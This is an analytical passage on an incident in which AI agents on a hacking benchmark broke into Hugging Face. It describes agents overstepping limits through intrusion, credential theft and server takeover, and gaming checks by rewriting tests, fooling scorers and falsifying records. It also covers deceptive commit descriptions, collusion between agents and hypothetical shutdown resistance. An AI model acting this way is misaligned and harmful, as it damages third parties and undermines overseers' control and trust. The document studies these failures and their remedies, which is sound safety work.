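| Limit broken | Unstated intention | Depends on the instructions | Stated limit | Unstated intention |
| Escalation | Nothing blocked it | Possible | Yes | Yes, it searched more widely |
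| Understanding | None needed | Often unclear | Generally knew it was out of scope | Knew the company was real but thought it had permission |

Coding agents are the most common case and the hardest to classify. Programmers use automatic tests to check that software works, and an agent that has to make them pass can delete or rewrite the ones that fail. According to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, such cheating largely stays within the organisation, while the July agents' cheating did not. The effects of cheating on tests stay inside the organisation only until someone releases the software, believing it works.

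Whether an agent that changes a test has broken a stated limit depends on what the user told it. Changing the test is disobedience if the user said to leave the tests alone, but it may be a reasonable reading of the task if the tests contradict the written description and the user has said nothing about the conflict.

Opus 4.7 tried to complete its exercise as specified, but attacked the wrong company because of how people had set the exercise up. This was not specification gaming, and a better scorer would not have helped, because the exercise defined success correctly.

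### Gaming in the aim and a side effect in the means

The Hugging Face intrusion combines the boat's failure with Opus 4.7's. Most of the agents sought a pass mark that they had not earned by the intended method, which is specification gaming. In pursuing it, they took over servers and copied private data, and the score did not penalise either. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this kind of damage a negative side effect.

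The agents could have gamed the score without breaking into anything. Submitting the flags they had calculated would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement without hurting anyone else, much like the boat in its lagoon. They went further because they believed the scorer was stricter than it was.

A score could also have measured an agent's skill correctly and still missed a break-in. Suppose OpenAI had built a scorer that nobody could fool. An agent with a difficult but possible task might still have broken into a company to use its computers, found a genuine solution there and passed.

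Infosecurity Magazine lists four conditions that make unintended hacking more likely: the task is difficult or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and the criteria don't include harm to others. The first two encourage gaming, and the last means that side effects don't affect the score. A wide range of tools makes both problems worse. OpenAI's test met all four conditions, although the agents thought that more than the final answer counted.

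### Is the difference one of degree or kind?

One view is that the July agents did what the boat did, with more skill and more access. Six years earlier, Krakovna and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which the designers of a system for directing traffic had assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the road network's software had no security flaws. A sufficiently clever agent could find one and exploit it. They regarded this as the same problem as a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. In both cases the designers' assumptions were wrong and the agent took advantage.

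Amodei and colleagues similarly argued that a workable hack becomes more likely as an agent grows more complex and has more strategies available. For example, the score of the robot with the larger battery became hackable only because the robot could do more. On this view, the boat stayed in its lagoon because it could only steer.

The opposing view is that knowingly breaking a limit is a different failure. Nobody had given the boat a rule in a form it could use, so it had none to break. The July agents had read that only the intended flaw counted, predicted how somebody might enforce this and worked to defeat the enforcement. Finding a loophole also doesn't require deceiving anyone, but Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change an innocuous description. They call this straightforwardly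 deceptive, and the description would have misled any employee who relied on it.

Capability limits how far an agent can get once it leaves its scope, but it doesn't determine whether it leaves. If capability and access explained everything, a more capable model with the same access would go out of bounds at least as often as a weaker one. The test results don't support this. The UK AI Security Institute found no clear link between capability and cheating, and GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, kept to its limits better than Sol in OpenAI's tests but worse in the institute's.

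Anthropic's 2025 training experiment is better evidence for a difference in kind. When the model was told that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of its wider misconduct disappeared. Its behaviour elsewhere therefore depended on whether cheating broke a rule, though the experiment can't show how much this mattered in July.

However, the second view doesn't easily explain what was special about the Hugging Face incident. A coding agent also knowingly breaks a stated limit when it edits a test after the user has told it not to, and most people would call that ordinary reward hacking. Agents also differ in how much they know. Some of the agents that cheated in the UK institute's tests may not have noticed the rule, and Opus 4.7 knew one important fact about its target but was wrong about another.

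Even the July rule was less clear than it looks. It came with a warning that any other approach would fail, which an agent trained to pursue scores could take as one more fact about the scorer to work around. This may help explain why the agents treated the rule as they did, but it doesn't excuse the attack on Hugging Face, which they generally knew was out of scope.

The two views rest on different comparisons. The disobedient coding agent differs from the boat in that it knowingly breaks a limit. The July agents differ from that coding agent mostly in having more skill, more time, other agents to work with and access to other people's systems. If that is right, the fault behind the intrusion is already present when an agent quietly rewrites a test it was told to leave alone, and researchers can study it there with much less risk.

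### What each label implies for the repair

The natural fix for specification gaming is a better task or a better scorer. For the boat, OpenAI suggested letting the agent learn from human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, adding some human feedback, or training on many similar games so that the agent could infer the goal of a race. Amodei and colleagues proposed a scorer that actively searches for cases where it gives high marks to bad work. They also proposed trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that an agent could exploit but shouldn't, with a monitor that stops any agent that does. OpenAI's planted flags work on a similar principle. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable agent might recognise a trip wire and avoid it while doing something less obvious.

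These repairs have limits. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through. The proof by Skalse and colleagues gives a reason to expect this to continue, because a score that no behaviour can exploit has to meet extremely strict conditions. A stricter scorer also might not have protected Hugging Face in July. If OpenAI had built the check that the agents imagined, it would have caught false passes, but agents with impossible tasks would have had the same reason to look for a way past it. Dropping those tasks, or giving credit for reporting them, would have removed that reason.

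Reward tampering calls for keeping the scorer and its records out of the agent's reach. Where that isn't possible, Amodei and colleagues suggest judging the agent on the outcome it is planning. The original scorer can then penalise a plan to replace it, which it couldn't do once the agent had replaced it.

Addressing side effects requires penalising damage or preventing it directly. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent for changing the world and also for being in a position to do so. Their example is a cleaning robot that carries a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there. An agent that collects other companies' passwords is also in a position to do damage.

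*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) surveys several other methods. In one, the designer sets a slack, the amount of expected score that an agent may give up to do less damage. Suppose an agent has no honest way to pass and a 2% chance of passing if it goes out of bounds. With a slack of 0.05 points, it can stop, because stopping lowers its expected score by only 0.02. If its chance rises to 20%, stopping would lower its expected score by 0.2, which exceeds the slack, so the designer has to increase the slack as the agent becomes more capable. The methods in the survey are generally meant for side effects that are undesirable but not critical to safety, and taking over a company's servers is much more serious than that.

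Goal misgeneralisation calls for more varied training. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. The equivalent for the July agents would be training tasks in which the agent should refuse another agent's request, or in which more access does not help. Making the agent more competent is not a substitute. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that a better understanding of the world can make matters worse if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, because the agent will pursue that goal more effectively.

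An agent that misunderstands its situation needs a correct set-up and a clear statement of what it may touch, like the operator's note that stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. Telling an agent again who owns the server doesn't help if it already knows it is out of scope. Developers have to train such an agent to put staying in scope above getting a passing score, and until they can show that the training has worked, they need barriers that hold whether or not the agent respects them.

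## How far the paperclip comparison holds

Calling the Hugging Face intrusion a small case of paperclip maximisation implies that a more capable agent with the same kind of goal would do more damage and eventually try to stop people from switching it off. If the comparison is only a figure of speech, developers may be able to solve most of the problem by fixing their tests and sandboxes.

### The case for the comparison

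Scott Alexander's best argument is that people had predicted this kind of failure and explained why it would happen. In Astral Codex Ten, he points to *AI 2027*, a forecast he helped write. It treated the harmlessness of early language models as a reprieve that would end once companies trained agents to succeed at tasks.

Alexander concedes that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill with some guardrails off, that it may have botched the sandbox, and that AI models had cheated on benchmarks for years. But he doesn't accept that an agent is any less misaligned because it was "only doing what it was told", since the paperclip maximiser also does what somebody told it to do.

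The forecast deserves some credit, but it isn't unique to the paperclip story. Anyone familiar with the older research on reward hacking could also have expected agents that were good at hacking to cheat by hacking. OpenAI's instructions restricted agents to one software flaw, so the agents were not just doing what they were told. Alexander, writing in July before the fuller accounts appeared, had assumed that the instructions didn't rule out breaking into other companies. The correction helps his larger argument, because a large gap in the instructions could have explained the intrusion without any goal learned in training.

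Alexander also cites a case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos came across a test's answer key on a misconfigured machine. One of Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal activity produced text about the model covering its tracks. He takes this as proof that a model can know it is breaking the rules and carry on. The July agents' chains of thought now support the same point more directly.

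Miessler bases the comparison on missing context. A person who asks an AI to pass a test assumes it won't commit crimes along the way, but the AI doesn't share that assumption. He stresses that the agents pursued the goal they were given, and says an AI that came up with its own goal would be a separate problem. He also calls the intrusion "a pretty benign thing that happened, all told", and says some internal restraint might have stopped the model before it did anything more dangerous.

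His diagnosis of missing context doesn't fit the July agents well. Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions stated the limit and that the agents discussed it extensively. The diagnosis fits Claude Opus 4.7 better, since that agent attacked a real company while mistakenly believing it had permission.

In *It's worse* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans recalls that he used to doubt stories in which an AI with a simple task, such as making paperclips, wipes out humanity. He had argued that people should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI development, because the dangers would come only with powerful AI that might also be very useful. After reading the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, he thinks that evidence has arrived, much sooner than he expected.

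Gans had said in advance what would change his mind, which makes his reversal more persuasive. But he changed his mind about the danger, and someone can accept that such agents are dangerous without believing that they maximise anything. His description of the intrusion also departs from the paperclip story. He says that the agents had found a way to cheat and then began a "Manhattan Project-like research exercise" to see whether they could get away with it, and that the intrusion was not an unintended consequence of trying to solve a clear problem.

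### The case against it

The sociologist Enrique Fernández-Macías argues that the agents had no goals of their own. In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, an essay published by Social Europe, he defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals" and proposes testing for it by asking whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. By his account, the agents failed this test because they kept working on tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Real agents, in his view, would have questioned the tasks or broken out to be free.

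He anticipates the objection that people also carry out absurd or harmful orders. He replies that a person who does so has to overcome their own judgement or discomfort, while an AI system has nothing to overcome.

Even if Fernández-Macías is right, his argument does little to weaken the comparison. The paperclip maximiser in Bostrom's factory story doesn't choose its goal either, and he sees "some similarity" between the two cases. His argument works better against the idea that the agents rebelled. It also assumes that a real agent would want freedom for its own sake. Under the theory of instrumental goals, an agent seeks freedom only if freedom helps it get something else it wants, so the fact that these agents didn't seek freedom is weak evidence about whether they had goals.

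Some agents refused to join the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and said, "We won't." Fernández-Macías attributes such refusals to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But the agents had also read different messages and reached different points in their work. Researchers could separate chance from the effects of these differences by restarting one agent many times from the moment it refused, changing one message at a time. Anthropic did something similar with its own models, but nobody can do it with OpenAI's research model while it is deactivated.

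The journalist Eoin Higgins disputes both the facts and the interpretation. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he argues that OpenAI failed to restrict its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. In his view, OpenAI either permitted the access or had inadequate guardrails. He thinks journalists and politicians then repeated a story that suits the AI industry. An OpenAI engineering lead had called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security", and one commentator saw "a whole emergent AI society" in the agents' messages.

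Higgins has a point about the coverage. A company that sells AI agents can benefit from a reputation for powerful ones, and "society" is too strong a word for a group that often ignored its own rules. He is also right that Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. But he is wrong that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI meant them to work alone, though they may have coordinated because it had trained models to collaborate in other settings.

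The agents were poorly restricted, which explains how they got out but not why they tried. In May, agents had already looked for ways out during tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI concluded that the intrusion was as much a failure of alignment as of security, although blaming only the sandbox would have made its models look better.

The disagreement is partly about whether to call the agents "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts it if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended, without malicious goals. The paperclip maximiser is rogue only in Hobbhahn's sense, so evidence that the agents weren't malicious doesn't weaken the comparison.

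OpenAI's explanation gives a different reason to doubt the comparison. OpenAI names four patterns that contributed to the intrusion: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The agents also ran without the protections that OpenAI's customers' agents have. If the intrusion required all these conditions at once, similar cases should be rare, and the paperclip story, in which the goal alone is enough, would be a poor guide to them.

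The conditions behind the July incident made one another more likely. An impossible task kept an agent running longer, which gave it more time to find other agents, and those agents gave it new goals. If four conditions were unrelated and each occurred in a tenth of runs, all four would coincide in only 1 run in 10,000. Impossible tasks were also not rare in ExploitGym. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, consider the incident consistent with a hypothesis that severe misalignment currently depends on context and that impossible tasks can trigger it. If so, such behaviour would be fairly predictable wherever those tasks occur.

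The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Not all were as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion, but they make it harder to treat the underlying behaviour as a peculiarity of one test.

The sharp fall in attacks under OpenAI's production instructions and software is a stronger objection to the comparison. A paperclip maximiser would keep its goal even if its standing instructions changed. The fall suggests that the models either have no such fixed goal or also give considerable weight to instructions. However, the production set-up may only make cheating look less likely to work, leaving the goal intact. OpenAI's result can't show which of these explanations is right.

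### Access, credentials and computing power

The comparison works best for the resources the agents acquired. They took credentials because these might give them access to other systems. After taking over the CyberGym installation at Modal, they used it as a base for later attacks. OpenAI says that the message board also let them pool computing resources from separate runs. The theory of instrumental goals predicts that agents will acquire resources like these, which were not part of any ExploitGym task but could help with one.

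Leech and Fraser go further, saying that two-thirds of new attackers were apparently motivated by "power-seeking". That figure matches the share of agents in the analysis by Wijk and colleagues that had access to shared equipment or credentials as one of several reasons. In the same analysis, the scorer and solutions were together the main reason for about 90 of the 100 agents, so access can have been the main reason for only about a tenth. Most of the other agents that sought access wanted it as a means to an end, which is closer to the paperclip story than a desire for power would be.

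The agents also gave up access fairly easily. PHASEONE[big], which coordinated much of the work, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the ExploitGym targets. After Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, one agent considered creating new ones but decided to wait. A maximiser with an open-ended goal would have had more reason to keep its access, because a large company's servers are useful for almost anything.

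Imitation of human hackers could also explain much of this behaviour. Human intruders routinely collect credentials and set up bases for later attacks, and language models learn from what people have written about such attacks. The evidence therefore fits the theory of instrumental goals but does not show that the agents worked out these steps for themselves.

### A goal with an end

Each agent was trying to pass one task, or at most to help a group of agents pass tasks on one benchmark. In the paperclip story, the machine has a reason to convert the whole planet only because more resources always serve its goal. Trying to pass a task or benchmark doesn't give an agent that reason, so the July intrusion doesn't directly support the most extreme part of the story.

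In practice, the pass mark did little to limit the agents. Many had the correct flag and kept working for days to make sure they would pass, much like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. The agents' budgets would eventually have stopped them, but a budget is imposed from outside and doesn't show when an agent would choose to stop.

Limiting each agent's goal also doesn't limit the harm they do together. The July case involved hundreds of agents with small goals and shared tools, unlike the single machine with a vast goal in the paperclip story. Wijk and colleagues report that after 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and began using the same system of signed messages. A company that keeps launching agents with difficult tasks keeps creating new reasons to cheat, even though no single agent has an unlimited goal.

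### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents sacrificed their own chance of passing for the group, so not every agent cared only about its own score. The agents could still have been pursuing a shared goal.

Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing and can give up its run to raise the chances of *n* other agents by *d* each. If its only goal is its own pass, it has no reason to do this, but if it counts every agent's pass equally, it should give up its run whenever *n* × *d* is greater than *p*. With 300 other agents and an increase of 0.01 percentage points for each, the others gain 0.03 expected passes, which is more than the 0.02 the agent loses if its own chance is 2%.

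One agent, KAM1196A, promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. After another agent argued that the information from the experiment would save hundreds of others, KAM1196A wrote "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" and apparently went ahead. By contrast, the agent that removed its own reporting device before submitting had estimated that its experiment had a less than 5% chance of helping and that the risk to its task was perhaps more than 20%.

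A paperclip maximiser would also sacrifice itself to get more paperclips, because survival is only a means to its goal. Copies with exactly the same goal would have no reason to compete. The sacrifices therefore suggest that the agents' goal might have been to get passes for the group rather than to pass one task. This makes the comparison more worrying in one respect, because operators can't rely on rivalry between agents to limit what they do together.

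However, KAM1196A also wrote about fairness and honouring its commitment. A paperclip maximiser would keep a promise only if this led to more paperclips. The agent may have been imitating the way people talk in teams, or applying a habit from its training in collaboration. Either would explain its words at least as well as a calculation about total passes.

### Rules the agents understood

The July agents had been told where to stop, whereas in the popular version of the paperclip story, disaster follows because nobody told the machine. This difference counts against Miessler's version of the comparison, and it makes clearer instructions less promising as a remedy on their own.

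The comparison holds better for Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's versions, in which a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would know that people hated what it was doing but wouldn't care. Still, the July agents are weak evidence for Yudkowsky's main fear, that training could produce a goal nobody would recognise as worthwhile or even familiar. Their apparent goal was a passing grade, which is very close to what OpenAI had been rewarding.

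The agents also seem to have had other motives that sometimes prevailed. OpenAI reports that some left the message board, and that others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. Leech and Fraser say that around 50 agents, or 10%, declined to join the attack. That is probably too confident, because the figure seems to come from Wijk and colleagues' finding that more than 90% of one group of 533 agents quickly joined, and some of the rest may have been slow or busy with something else.

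A paperclip maximiser has only one final goal, so it could never refuse on ethical grounds to make paperclips. If some agents really refused for the reasons they gave, their training had given them a motive that could compete with the score. That motive was too weak in July to stop the attack, but developers may be able to strengthen it.

### No sign of resistance to shutdown

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any July agent resisted being switched off, which Omohundro expected his chess robot to do. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a truly rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. On the published evidence, the July agents belong in the first group.

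The agents may not have had much opportunity to resist being shut down, because Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they expected it when many of them stopped at once on 12 July. OpenAI began stopping other runs on 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to a research cluster supporting its virtual machines. That access might have helped them resist, but OpenAI doesn't say whether those agents knew that people were trying to stop them.

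Agents did try to preserve their work. Some copied their notes to the message board so the notes would survive if their environments reset, and PHASEONE10841 passed its research to an agent with a larger budget. Other agents tried to cause resets. This looks more like concern for the project than for staying switched on. It is consistent with a paperclip maximiser that had a successor to continue its work, but also with ordinary good practice on a long software project.

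Wijk and colleagues write in their summary that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", despite their efforts to falsify records. This makes the incident less like Bostrom's scenario, in which a system hides its plans from the people who could stop it. It is only modest reassurance, though, because the agents had little contact with people, and an agent that doesn't think of people as obstacles has no reason to deceive them.

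### Habits that can look like goals

Alexander gives a much stranger example of training gone wrong. On about 5% of unrelated requests, GPT-5.1 would silently open a calculator and add 1 and 1. Training had apparently rewarded using the calculator in some setting, and the habit spread to requests where it was useless. In May 2026, people similarly claimed that a trained habit of mentioning goblins showed paperclip dynamics without agency.

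These cases partly resemble the paperclip story, because training strengthened behaviour that nobody wanted and more of it didn't make the model more useful. They support the general point that rewards can have odd results, but they are weaker parallels than the Hugging Face intrusion because they involve no pursuit of a goal. Nobody has shown that a model with the calculator habit looks for another calculator when the first is taken away, or that a model that often mentions goblins acquires credentials so that it can mention them more. The July agents kept changing their methods when something blocked them, which made them dangerous and makes it useful to describe them in terms of goals.

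### What would strengthen or weaken the comparison

The July records can't settle whether the agents had a stable goal, because several explanations predict much the same behaviour. Experiments could separate them.

| Situation to test | Result that would strengthen the comparison | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent learns that its run will end before it can pass | It blocks the shutdown, and does so more often than an agent that has finished its task | It lets the run end even when blocking the shutdown would be easy |
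| An agent has a confirmed pass and budget left | It keeps collecting access and credentials | It stops |
| Researchers change only the wording of its instructions | It keeps going out of bounds about as often | It mostly stays within its limits |
| Researchers compare a model before and after training on task success | Escalation appears mainly after the training | Escalation is about as common beforehand |
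| Someone closes the route that earned a reward in training | It finds a different route to the same result | It repeats the old action or gives up |

The shutdown test would probably be the most informative, but only if researchers compare agents' responses before and after they finish a task. Language models are trained on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and a model copying those stories might resist in both cases, while one protecting its goal should resist mainly when it has something left to do. Researchers would also need to make the shutdown believable, since an agent may behave differently if the shutdown looks like a test.

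Outside researchers could run several of these tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and is available to customers. Only OpenAI can compare versions of its research model from different stages of training, if it has kept them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including by examining what "motives" drove an agent and how training produced them. Alexander's explanation will remain largely untested until somebody investigates the July agents in this way.
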